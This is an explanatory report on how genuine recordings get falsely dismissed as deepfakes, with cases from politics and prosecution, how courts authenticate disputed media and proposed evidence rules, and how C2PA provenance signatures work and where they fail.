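Netanyahu's café video, described at the start of this report, was also meant to prove that a leader was alive. Besides questioning his fingers, doubters asked why his cup stayed full after a big gulp and compared his ears with older photographs, according to *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on a Greek technology site. Detection tools gave conflicting results, and the chatbot Grok reportedly told users that AI had made the video.

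In all three cases, the man in the recording wanted people to believe it was real. The doubt helped his opponents, such as the Iranian media promoting the rumour of Netanyahu's death. Many of the people who spread the doubt were probably sincere, so "liar's dividend" is a poor name for what his opponents gained. These leaders could at least respond, because a prime minister can keep appearing in public until a rumour about his death becomes absurd.

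### A minister and two tapes

A case from India is closer to what Chesney and Citron had in mind, since the man on the recording called it fake himself. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling party, the BJP, in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second audio clip in which a voice like that of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the clip "machine-generated". Annamalai then released a clearer 56-second clip in which the same voice disparaged the minister's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" and pointed out that nobody had said where either clip came from.

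Three teams of analysts tested both clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). All three judged the second clip authentic, but they disagreed about the first. One team found it too noisy to judge, and another called it "very likely fake". The third, at the University of Naples, compared it with 50 minutes of the minister's speeches and found that the opening matched his voice but the rest diverged from it, perhaps because of the noise.

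So Thiagarajan may have been right about one clip and wrong about the other. A genuine second clip makes the first more believable but doesn't prove the first is real, because someone with one real recording could have forged another to go with it. The tests also can't show whether anyone in the party stole money, only whether the minister said so.

His advice never to trust audio without a source is sound and much the same as Harris's, but it also served his interests. In a statement quoted by The Hindu, he complained that newspapers and broadcasters were spreading "fabricated, malicious third-hand information", which shifted the question from his party's money to journalism. He was no longer finance minister when the test results came out, so if the denial helped him, it did not keep him in that job.

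### The mother accused of making a deepfake

In March 2021 Matthew Weintraub, the district attorney of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, told reporters that a local woman, Raffaela Spone, had used AI to fabricate compromising images of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. The best-known item was a video of a girl vaping, which the squad's rules forbade. The girl said someone had altered it. The police officer who judged it to be a deepfake had relied on what he called his "naked eye" and later testified that he had no training in spotting deepfakes.

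Four days after the press conference, the deepfake expert Henry Ajder explained publicly why the video was very unlikely to be a deepfake. The vape, the girl's hand and a cloud of smoke all passed in front of her face, which software of the time could hardly have faked. In a sworn statement obtained by Gizmodo, another teenager said she had been in the room when a friend filmed the video. Her mother said in the same statement that she had called the district attorney's office after seeing the press conference to say that he had got things wrong. Weintraub kept repeating the deepfake claim in interviews for about two months.

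In May he acknowledged that the police could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter's rivals* (2022) reports that prosecutors dropped the cyber-harassment charges just before the trial in March 2022, where one of them told the jury that the state was not alleging a deepfake and that it "doesn't matter". The jury still convicted Spone of three counts of harassment for sending anonymous messages about the girls. An appeal court upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge Panella.

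Spone was therefore guilty of something, but not of making deepfakes, the accusation that had made her famous. According to her defamation lawsuit, more than 6,000 articles linked her to the deepfake allegations. *Believe it or not* (Kleeman, 2024) reports that she lost friends and received death threats. Weintraub, meanwhile, went on national television to warn the public about a new danger, and Spone's lawyer accused him of doing so to advance his career. He may also have believed his officers, at least at first, since a prosecutor who had read about deepfakes would have found the story plausible.

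Calling a genuine recording fake implies that somebody faked it. In politics the supposed forger is usually vague, such as "enemies" or "the other side", so nobody in particular suffers. In this case the police had the supposed forger's name and address, so the claim could harm a specific person.

### Who gains

The cases suggest that a prominent position matters more than a good argument when someone calls genuine material fake. Dastis and Weintraub could each reach a national audience before anyone had checked their claims, and neither offered technical evidence.

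Governments accused of abuses can benefit from calling the evidence fake even if they convince nobody. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Rest of World that Myanmar's army had dismissed real evidence of human rights violations as fake. Foreign governments that are unsure what happened have a reason to wait, and that delay is usually enough for an army that wants to avoid outside interference. In Hyska's terms, the army only has to prevent the abuse from becoming common knowledge.

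Partisans gain something less tangible. Ternovski and colleagues recount that when Donald Trump posted a video in January 2021 conceding that he had lost the presidential election, some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake. Trump hadn't asked them to, but by rejecting the video they could go on believing that he had not given up.

Someone who calls genuine evidence fake may only need the doubt to last until a deadline. An expert disputed the claim about the cheerleading video after four days, but the prosecutor took two months to withdraw it. A candidate who called a genuine recording fake a week before an election would need the doubt to last only that week. Reporters might damage his reputation by later proving the recording genuine, but the vote would already be over. The same applies to a minister who only has to get through a parliamentary debate, or a commander who wants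 to finish an operation.

It is hard to show that any of these people benefited. Experiments have found that a false denial can win a politician some support, but nobody measured support before and after the denials described here. Thiagarajan lost his ministry, the soldiers in Gabon were arrested, and Weintraub was sued. The clearest gains went to people who needed only to change the subject or get more time.

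### Who loses

The café that Netanyahu visited could publish its own pictures, and journalists around the world wanted to know whether he was alive. Someone who films a beating on a phone has no such help. If an official calls her video fake, she has to persuade strangers that it is real, and may have to reveal her name and address to do it.

Such a witness can suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who argued against gullibility) calls testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines it as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man, is on trial in Alabama for a rape he did not commit, and the white jurors cannot bring themselves to take his word over a white woman's, despite strong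 evidence that he is telling the truth.

A viewer who doubts every anonymous clip equally, because she thinks many of them are fake, will sometimes wrong an honest witness, but she isn't prejudiced, so this isn't testimonial injustice. If her assumptions about protesters make her doubt a protester's clip more than an equally anonymous clip that favours the police, that is testimonial injustice. The possibility that a clip is AI-generated makes this prejudice harder to notice, because she can think "that shadow looks wrong" instead of "I don't believe people like that". She may not realise that she never inspects the shadows in the other side's videos.

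One of the Catalan photographs showed riot police carrying away an elderly woman. A Spanish news site claimed that she was a friend of a Basque separatist whom it called a terrorist. Fact-checkers found her and established that she was somebody else. The false claim could have prejudiced readers against seeing her as a victim, even if they accepted that the photograph was real.

Spone's case is a less clear example of testimonial injustice. The press compared her with a Texas mother who had tried to have a rival cheerleader's mother killed, and the stereotype of the ruthless "cheer mom" probably made the accusation easier to believe. But the police also had evidence that she had sent the messages, which gave them some reason to distrust her denials. The teenage witness said that nobody had contacted her or her mother during the investigation. Fricker argues that failing to ask people what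 they know can itself be a testimonial injustice if prejudice is the reason, but here the reason may just have been careless police work.

### Proving that a recording is real

In March 2023 WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which lets journalists, fact-checkers and activists send disputed recordings to forensic experts. The Force arranged the tests of the Tamil Nadu and Sudan recordings. It is small; its pilot used about 40 experts to analyse dozens of clips, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

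In WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), Gregory said that a third of the cases sent to the Force involve the liar's dividend or plausible deniability, where people deny that an event occurred and leave human rights groups to prove that it did. This isn't the share of recordings that turned out to be genuine. Some of those denials may have been true, and some were never settled. Gregory described three of the Force's cases in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*:

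- A politician called a voter gullible and encouraged others to lie to them. The audio was real.
- A military leader called over a walkie-talkie for the bombing of civilians. The experts could not tell whether the audio was real.
- A politician claimed that recordings of him were AI-generated. They were real.

The second case is the most worrying, because if that recording was genuine, the commander denied it falsely and benefited from the uncertainty. WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result in 36 per cent of the cases analysed. If the tools fail at least as often on genuine recordings as on fakes, someone who falsely calls a genuine recording fake has a better than one-in-three chance that the tools won't settle the matter.

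Detectors work worst on the kind of recording that witnesses usually make. Apps compress a video each time somebody shares it, which destroys the traces that detectors rely on (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*). Music and overlapping voices do the same to audio. Some of the Force's experts turned down cases because the file quality was too poor. Many detectors also analyze mainly faces, so they are of little use for footage of explosions or fires.

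Proving that a recording is genuine is harder than proving that it is fake. One clear trace of AI can expose a forgery, but finding no trace doesn't rule out a better forgery or an actor doing an impression. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) includes the example of a leaked call in which Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia, appeared to plan the disruption of an election. The experts received only a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device. A linguist who is a native Spanish speaker helped to confirm from the rhythm and grammar that the voice was his, but few local newsrooms have that kind of expertise on call.

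People can also discredit genuine material by accident. Gregory describes users who sharpen a real photograph with AI. A detector then flags the photograph, and others call the whole scene fake. Or someone makes a playful AI picture of a real protest, it circulates as news, and people who learn it is synthetic conclude that the protest never happened.

Journalists who investigate visual evidence have changed how they work. Hadi Al Khatib, founder of the Syrian Archive, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that his team now disbelieves what it finds online until other sources support it, which it did not do in 2011. Imogen Piper of the *Washington Post* worries more about proving that something is real than proving that it is synthetic, and she now works more with reporters on the ground. Robert Trafford's colleagues at Forensic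 Architecture, a research group that reconstructs violent events, interview more witnesses and rely on material from private groups whose members already trust them.

These methods are slower and more expensive, and they require something to compare. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says that far less footage has come out of Gaza and Iran than came out of Syria and Ukraine, partly because people who commit abuses have learned that video can endanger them. When an army cuts off the internet, a second, independent clip is less likely to appear, which makes the first easier to deny.

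Bellingcat, an investigative group, has tried to counter false denials by publishing sooner. After the shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, it posted its findings as it made them instead of waiting a day for a finished article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, expected the US government to make false statements and wanted reporters to have verified footage when they questioned officials. Publishing quickly leaves less time for a false denial to go unchallenged, but it also raises the risk of a mistake. In October 2023, several newsrooms analysed the same genuine footage of an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, reached conflicting conclusions and had to publish corrections.

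### Why cases can't show how common this is

These cases prove that people call genuine recordings fake, and that it can take months to establish the truth. They provide almost no evidence of how often such denials happen or succeed, because they are not a random sample. A denial becomes well known only if somebody important made it, reporters took an interest, and experts could test the recording.

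Suppose that people falsely call 1,000 genuine recordings fake in a year. In 900 cases, nobody believes the denial and nobody writes about it. In another 80, reporters prove the recording genuine, but in half of these the denier has already benefited. In the remaining 20, the denial succeeds, and the recording is accepted as fake or its status is never resolved. A researcher who collects published cases finds only the 80 and concludes that half of all false denials benefit the denier. The true share is 6 per cent, made up of 40 of the reported cases and the 20 that were never exposed.

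Different numbers could produce the opposite error. If most successful denials are never exposed, a collection of exposed ones makes lying look less useful than it is. Any list of false denials would omit the walkie-talkie recording, whether or not the commander said those words. It would also omit a video that a witness didn't post because she expected people to call it AI.

WITNESS's figure of a third has the same limitation, because fact-checkers send the Force only the cases they can't resolve themselves. Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of genuine content as AI is rising even faster than AI manipulation. Their claim deserves weight because they see more disputed material than almost anybody, but they give no counts. Their partners may also have become quicker to refer such disputes as the liar's dividend became better known.

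To find out how common false denials are, researchers would have to start with the recordings instead of the disputes. They could take every bystander video of police violence that a group of newsrooms verified in a given year, then record how many were called fake, by whom, and whether an inquiry or prosecution followed anyway. Doing the same for videos from 2015 would show whether "it's AI" has increased denials or mostly replaced older excuses, such as "it's staged" or "it's from another country".

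## Disputed recordings in court

A politician who calls a genuine recording fake on television may never have to support the claim. In court, a judge or jury has to evaluate the recording, and the rules of evidence determine what each side must show.

### How a recording becomes evidence

In US federal courts, anyone who offers a recording as evidence must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge need only decide whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. Testimony from someone who knows about it, such as the person who filmed it, is usually enough. The jury then sees the recording, hears the other side challenge it, and decides how much weight to give it.

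Suppose a woman testifies in court that she filmed a clip of officers beating a man outside a police station. A judge who thinks the clip is only 40 per cent likely to be genuine should still admit it if reasonable jurors could believe her.

Deepfakes strain this arrangement because an honest witness can be wrong. A mother might sincerely swear that a cloned voice is her son's. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* points out that records of who has held a file can show that nobody changed it after investigators collected it, but not that it was genuine when somebody first uploaded it. A lawyer can also say of any recording that AI might have made it.

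### Claims that a recording might be fake

In *Huang v. Tesla*, Tesla's lawyers cited deepfakes in a dispute over recorded statements by Elon Musk. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. His family wanted to question Musk under oath about the statements, including one from 2016 that Teslas could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. Tesla said that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes, but it didn't say that any particular recording was fake.

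Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling", because famous people could then say whatever they liked in public and disown it later. In a tentative ruling in April 2023, she ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. This gave the court a way to check the recordings without a deepfake detector. The family and Tesla settled a year later.

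Guy Reffitt, a Texan, was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested that video evidence against him might be deepfaked but offered nothing to support this. The court let jurors see the recordings, and they also heard from police officers who confronted Reffitt, a man who travelled with him to Washington, and his son. To believe the deepfake theory, jurors would have had to reject all of these witnesses' testimony too. They convicted him on all five counts in March 2022.

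*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar response in Canada. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), by contrast, the video itself was fabricated. The plaintiffs in this California housing dispute, who had no lawyer, submitted what they said was a recording of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat and disjointed, her face was blurry and her expressions kept repeating. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case as a punishment. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes what appears to be this case as one of the earliest in which a court penalised someone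 for submitting AI-generated video.

A judge who refused to hear any claim of fakery because of cases like Tesla's would have missed the fake in *Mendones*. But Kolakowski caught it just by watching the video, which works only while fakes are this crude.

### Judging exhibits by eye

Tan and colleagues tested how well people and AI models recognise fake photographs of the kind used in small civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which made 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Each of 136 people without forensic training then judged 20 images, half of them genuine. Four general-purpose AI models and three specialised detectors judged all 1,400 images.

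| | Genuine images rejected | Fakes missed | Fakes missed from the hardest generator for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 35% | 52% |
| Four AI models, average | 0% | 56% | 94% |
| Best specialised detector | At most 2.5% | 91% | 89% |

*Percentages for people and AI models leave out "unsure" answers.*

People's d′ was about 0.76, almost the same as in the DF26 video test, and they showed little bias towards answering "real" or "fake". They did worst on genuine receipts, rejecting 51 per cent of them, often because of creases and warped paper, though real receipts have both. The slowest fifth of answers took about two minutes each and were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest fifth. People probably spent longest on the hardest images, but the extra time evidently didn't make up for the difficulty.

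The AI models' mistakes were much more one-sided. None of the four called a genuine photograph synthetic, so a verdict of "synthetic" was strong evidence that an image was fake. But the models also called 94 per cent of the fakes from the hardest generator real. If an image is either genuine or from that generator, a verdict of "real" should therefore multiply the odds that it is genuine by only about 1.06. A party who presents such a verdict as proof of authenticity would be misleading the court.

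The models' perfect record on genuine photographs also calls for some caution. The images came from public collections and the web, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even with no errors in 200 images, the true error rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

Requiring at least two detectors to agree can reduce false accusations against genuine exhibits. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, 28 per cent of genuine photographs were flagged by at least one of five detection methods, but only 2 per cent were flagged by two or more. Requiring two flags reduced the share of fakes caught only from 98 to 91.5 per cent. The genuine photographs were old pictures from Flickr, so the result may not hold for compressed phone footage.

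Legal training doesn't seem to help people tell synthetic media from authentic media. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or synthetic. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and those with legal training did no better than the rest. Participants were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as authentic and to dismiss genuine video and text as synthetic.

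People who do worse than chance must be relying on misleading signs, as with the creased receipts. But with only 28 items, a few unusually misleading ones could produce this result. It is therefore stronger evidence that judges have no special skill than that people generally do worse than chance.

Participants in both experiments judged items outside a trial. Real jurors also hear witnesses, learn where an exhibit came from and debate it. A mock-jury experiment could show whether this context keeps jurors from wrongly doubting genuine recordings. Some juries would hear only the evidence, while others would also hear a lawyer say that AI could have made the recording. The researchers would then compare the juries' verdicts and their belief in the recording.

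### Whether courts already have the tools they need

The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argued in "'Deepfakes' in the Courtroom" (2020) that courts could largely handle deepfakes with their existing authentication rules, expert witnesses, cross-examination and penalties for misconduct. They had dealt with forged documents and altered photographs long before deepfakes. *Abductive Corroboration* compares the liar's dividend to an excuse courts have already met, the "Trojan horse" defence, in which someone accused of having illegal files says that malware put them on the computer.

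The cases so far mostly support Pfefferkorn. Judges used sworn questioning in the Tesla case and dismissal in *Mendones*, and corroborating witnesses helped convict Reffitt. Judges can also stop lawyers from encouraging general distrust. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court upheld a decision barring the defence from showing jurors how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

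*Lee v. City of Troy* (2021) shows a weakness in relying on such powers. A defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court reversed the judgment against the plaintiff, but only after the jury had heard the claim.

Claims of this kind still seem to be rare in federal courts. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45 per cent) responded. Only 15 of those who responded, or 1.6 per cent, had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen it once. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that an unsupported challenge would fail in most federal courtrooms.

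Unlike a collection of famous cases, the survey gives some idea of how common these disputes are. But it would miss a plaintiff who accepted a low settlement because she feared her video would be challenged. It also covered only federal courts, while *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images.

The survey also cannot count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa recounts a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without saying why, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings. The case is still some evidence against Pfefferkorn's view, because a grand jury had charged somebody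 before any of the tools she lists applied.

### The proposed American rules

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has worked on two proposals about AI, only one of which concerns deepfakes.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party admits came from AI, such as a facial-recognition match presented by an employee who doesn't know how the software works. The party would have to show that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. After mixed comments, the committee revised the proposal to require advance notice and, ordinarily, an expert. In May 2026 it decided to study the revised version further instead of publishing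 it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Draft Rule 901(c) covers recordings that one side says are fake. The committee has not approved or published the draft. In May it saw no present need for the rule because so few courts had faced the problem, but it wanted a text ready in case that changed. In October 2026 it heard from experts, including Shira Anderson of OpenAI, who doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in the future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the AI rules project.

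The draft has two steps. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. The judge who thought the police clip was 40 per cent likely to be genuine would then have to keep it from the jury. A committee note on the draft adds that testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a good fake could fool the witness.

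The draft would therefore block a challenge based only on the fact that deepfakes exist. It might protect genuine recordings less well against objections that sound more specific. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested listing eight facts that could support a challenge. They include missing metadata (the technical details stored with a file), unexplained compression and the lack of an original file. A genuine clip that a witness received through a messaging app could easily have all three. The party offering it might then need the original phone, a second recording or an expert.

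It is also unclear whether a sworn denial would meet the first step. If the man in a recording testifies that he never said those words, he is a witness with knowledge, whose testimony is usually enough to support a finding under the existing rule. But his denial doesn't address whether AI was involved, and Capra's list includes contradicting evidence only if it is *independent*. If a denial is enough, a liar can raise the standard for a genuine recording by committing perjury, but if it isn't, an innocent person shown in a flawless deepfake may be unable to meet the first step.

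Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the first step easier by requiring only a specific reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item. Courts would then routinely consider technical tests, the item's origin and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. This would help more people who face deepfakes but also make genuine recordings easier to challenge.

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has also drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

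### The cost of objecting and the cost of answering

A lawyer can claim in one sentence that a recording is fake, but the other side may need the original device, platform records, specialist software and an expert witness to answer that claim.

An objection to a recording can therefore save a party money even if it fails. Suppose a tenant is suing her landlord for $20,000 and has a 70 per cent chance of winning with her recording in evidence. Her claim is worth $14,000 on average. If she has to spend $8,000 on an expert to answer an objection, it is worth only $6,000, even if she is certain to defeat the objection. The landlord can then offer her $7,000 to settle, and she would be better off accepting.

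Making it harder to object to recordings would protect people who offer authentic ones, but it would hurt defendants who are victims of deepfakes. These defendants may also be unable to afford an expert, and the prosecution may have the only original file. If courts ignored every objection until somebody proved the recording false, these defendants could never begin to challenge it.

### A proposal for the International Criminal Court

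*Synthetic Doubt* proposes a procedure intended to avoid both problems at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Its judges have not yet ruled on a fully developed claim that evidence is a deepfake, but the court already relies on online video. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over executions that videos on social media appeared to show. Under the proposal, a dispute about such videos would go through three stages.

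1. The party offering the video explains where it came from, who collected it, how they preserved it and what supports the claimed time and place. A decisive video needs a fuller account than a background picture. A missing provenance record normally counts for nothing, especially for old or reposted footage from a war zone.
2. The objector gives a reason specific to this video, such as conflicting versions, a gap in its history, or a detector result for a particular face or stretch of sound. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough, and neither is a screenshot of a detector's score. The judges should ask for less if the other side holds the material that the objector would need.
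3. The judges order a review in proportion to the doubt and to the video's importance. They might just ask for the best available file and the collection notes, or they might order limited expert evidence. If a serious doubt about a central video remains, they can give it much less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

The table sets out how this differs from the American approaches.

| | What the objector must show | What the party offering the recording must show |
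|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 now | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it | After a successful challenge, that it is more likely genuine than not |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | A specific reason to believe AI made or materially altered it | After a successful challenge, that it is more likely genuine than not |
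| *Synthetic Doubt* | A reason specific to the recording | A basic account of its origin, then whatever the judges' review requires |

The proposal's second stage has the same weakness as Capra's list, because it also counts missing originals and unexplained compression as specific reasons. A commander could raise them against most genuine footage from a war. Under the American draft, the jury would then see the recording only if it met a fixed, higher standard. The judges in The Hague, however, could settle the challenge by looking at some collection notes and finding that three witnesses describe the same event.

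### The presumption of innocence

The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, puts the burden of proving guilt on the prosecutor. Under Article 67, the accused also must not bear "any onus of rebuttal", meaning any duty to disprove the case against them. Requiring the accused to give reasons for doubting a video might seem to impose such a duty.

*Synthetic Doubt* answers that the accused has to give a reason for challenging the video, not prove that it is false. If the accused gives no reason, the only consequence is that the video gets no extra review. The accused can still question witnesses and argue that the video deserves little weight, and the prosecutor must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors who challenge a defence video must also give a reason. The article also points out that the court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without requiring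 them to prove their innocence.

The comparison with alibis is only partly convincing. A defendant with an alibi can say where he was, but an innocent man who appears in a deepfake may not know who made it or how, and can honestly say only that the event never happened. The proposal helps him somewhat, because the lack of other evidence supporting a central video counts as a specific reason to dispute it. The article acknowledges that if judges required an expert report before considering his challenge, they would come close to what Article 67 forbids.

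The article also distinguishes doubt about a recording from reasonable doubt about guilt. Judges can find a video unreliable and still convict on other evidence. But if the video is the only evidence, the two kinds of doubt are almost the same. Judges who thought such a video was 80 per cent likely to be genuine could properly admit it but would then have to acquit, even if the accused had never given a reason to doubt it.

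## How provenance records and watermarks work, and where they fail

Much of the work in a court dispute over a recording goes into finding out where it came from, often years after it was made. A provenance record preserves that information from the start. The camera records when and how it made the file, then signs that record cryptographically. With a watermark, the company that runs an AI model hides a signal in the model's output so that software can recognise it later. Someone with a genuine photograph can point to its provenance record, but watermarks help her only by exposing other people's fakes, and a forger can use them to discredit her photograph.

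### One photograph, from camera to reader

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Version 2.4 appeared in April 2026. Records that follow the standard are publicly called Content Credentials, and C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of them. The standard relies on X.509 certificates, which browsers also use to check the identity of websites, because C2PA's engineers preferred existing technology to new inventions (C2PA, 2025).

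Suppose a newspaper photographer with a C2PA camera photographs police officers beating a man outside a railway station.

1. **Capture.** The camera saves the picture and writes some statements about it, such as the model of camera, the time and perhaps the place.
2. **Hash.** The camera runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's.
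3. **Signature.** The camera combines the hash and the statements into a record, called a manifest, and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
4. **Certificate.** The camera attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms whose public key this is. An outside service may add a timestamp.
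5. **Edits.** At the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, which changes its hash. The editing software therefore writes a second manifest with the new hash, a list of the edits and the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key.
6. **Check.** A reader opens the published picture in a validator, a program that verifies the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones, and calculates the hash again to see whether it matches.

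*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, describes these checks. If somebody erases one of the officers from the signed picture, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The forger could write a new record, but he would have to sign it with his own key, not the newspaper's.

A successful check shows that a particular key signed the statements about a file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature protects. It doesn't show that the statements are true. The photographer could have hired actors, or the newspaper could have printed the wrong city in the caption. Somebody could also use a C2PA camera to photograph an AI-generated image of a beating on a sharp screen, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital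 Proof* adds that a record can't establish whether a picture leaves out important context, such as what happened a minute earlier.

Young and colleagues nevertheless call a signature on the original file "the only trustable protection" against claims that a real recording is fake. This is an overstatement, because the witnesses at Guy Reffitt's trial protected the recordings of him well enough without one. But a signature does answer the specific claim that software generated an image. If the police say this about the photograph, the newspaper can show that a camera signed it, and the police then have to argue that the scene was staged or the camera was compromised.

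### A camera that signed a fake

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, as part of a service that Nikon (2025) said "increases the credibility of images". Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He did not need to steal the private key, because the camera has a mode that combines several exposures into one picture, and it signed the result without checking that it had taken all of them.

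Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked the certificates in November 2025.

Revoking a certificate is the normal remedy when somebody has misused a key, but it works only if validators check for revocations. In September 2025 the available tools did not check by default. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still accepted the signature on an AI image from the Nikon camera. Another validator rejected it, and neither reported the revocation.

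To protect privacy, the standard makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The only method it permits is to ask an online service about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what people are looking at. Downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would reveal much less, but the standard forbids it.

Revocation also takes proof away from people who did nothing wrong. Nikon warned users that the credentials on all pictures signed in those first weeks "cannot be used as proof of provenance". If one of those pictures had shown the beating outside the station, the police could truthfully have said that the camera's maker no longer vouched for it, leaving the photographer in a weaker position than if she had never mentioned the signature.

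The Nikon flaw was a mistake in one product, but a more general problem is that the person holding the device may be the attacker. Young and colleagues consider phones fairly well protected, because Android and iOS can keep the signing program out of the owner's reach. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the records. They also consider an offline camera without a secure chip too weak to support a high-confidence result. Since version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) released in January, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing device is, but validators still need a way to explain this to readers.

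### Time, place and age

Golaszewski and colleagues tested versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and concluded that people should not yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Several of the flaws they found could cast doubt on a genuine photograph as well as lend credibility to a fake.

One weakness is that an attacker can replace the timestamp without invalidating the record. The outside service adds the timestamp to protect the signature, but nothing the camera signed refers to it. An old photograph could then look recent. Someone who wanted to discredit the picture of the beating could also circulate a copy with a date that doesn't fit the event, and point to the contradiction.

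The location can be false too. A hash can't cover the whole file, because the record sits inside the file and can't contain its own hash. The standard also lets manufacturers exclude other parts so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS location. The researchers inserted a false one, and a validator displayed it without detecting the change.

Provenance records can also become unverifiable over time. Arizona's Secretary of State, whose office runs the state's elections, signed an image in a pilot programme. The image passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Some signed files have become unverifiable within months, partly because certificates expire. Evidence may be needed for much longer, since American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and a war crimes trial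 may begin decades after the events.

C2PA certifies products based largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code. Version 2.3 adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, and version 2.4 adopted none. Most of these weaknesses make little difference when nobody is attacking a picture, but the pictures that most need a record are those that somebody has a strong motive to attack.

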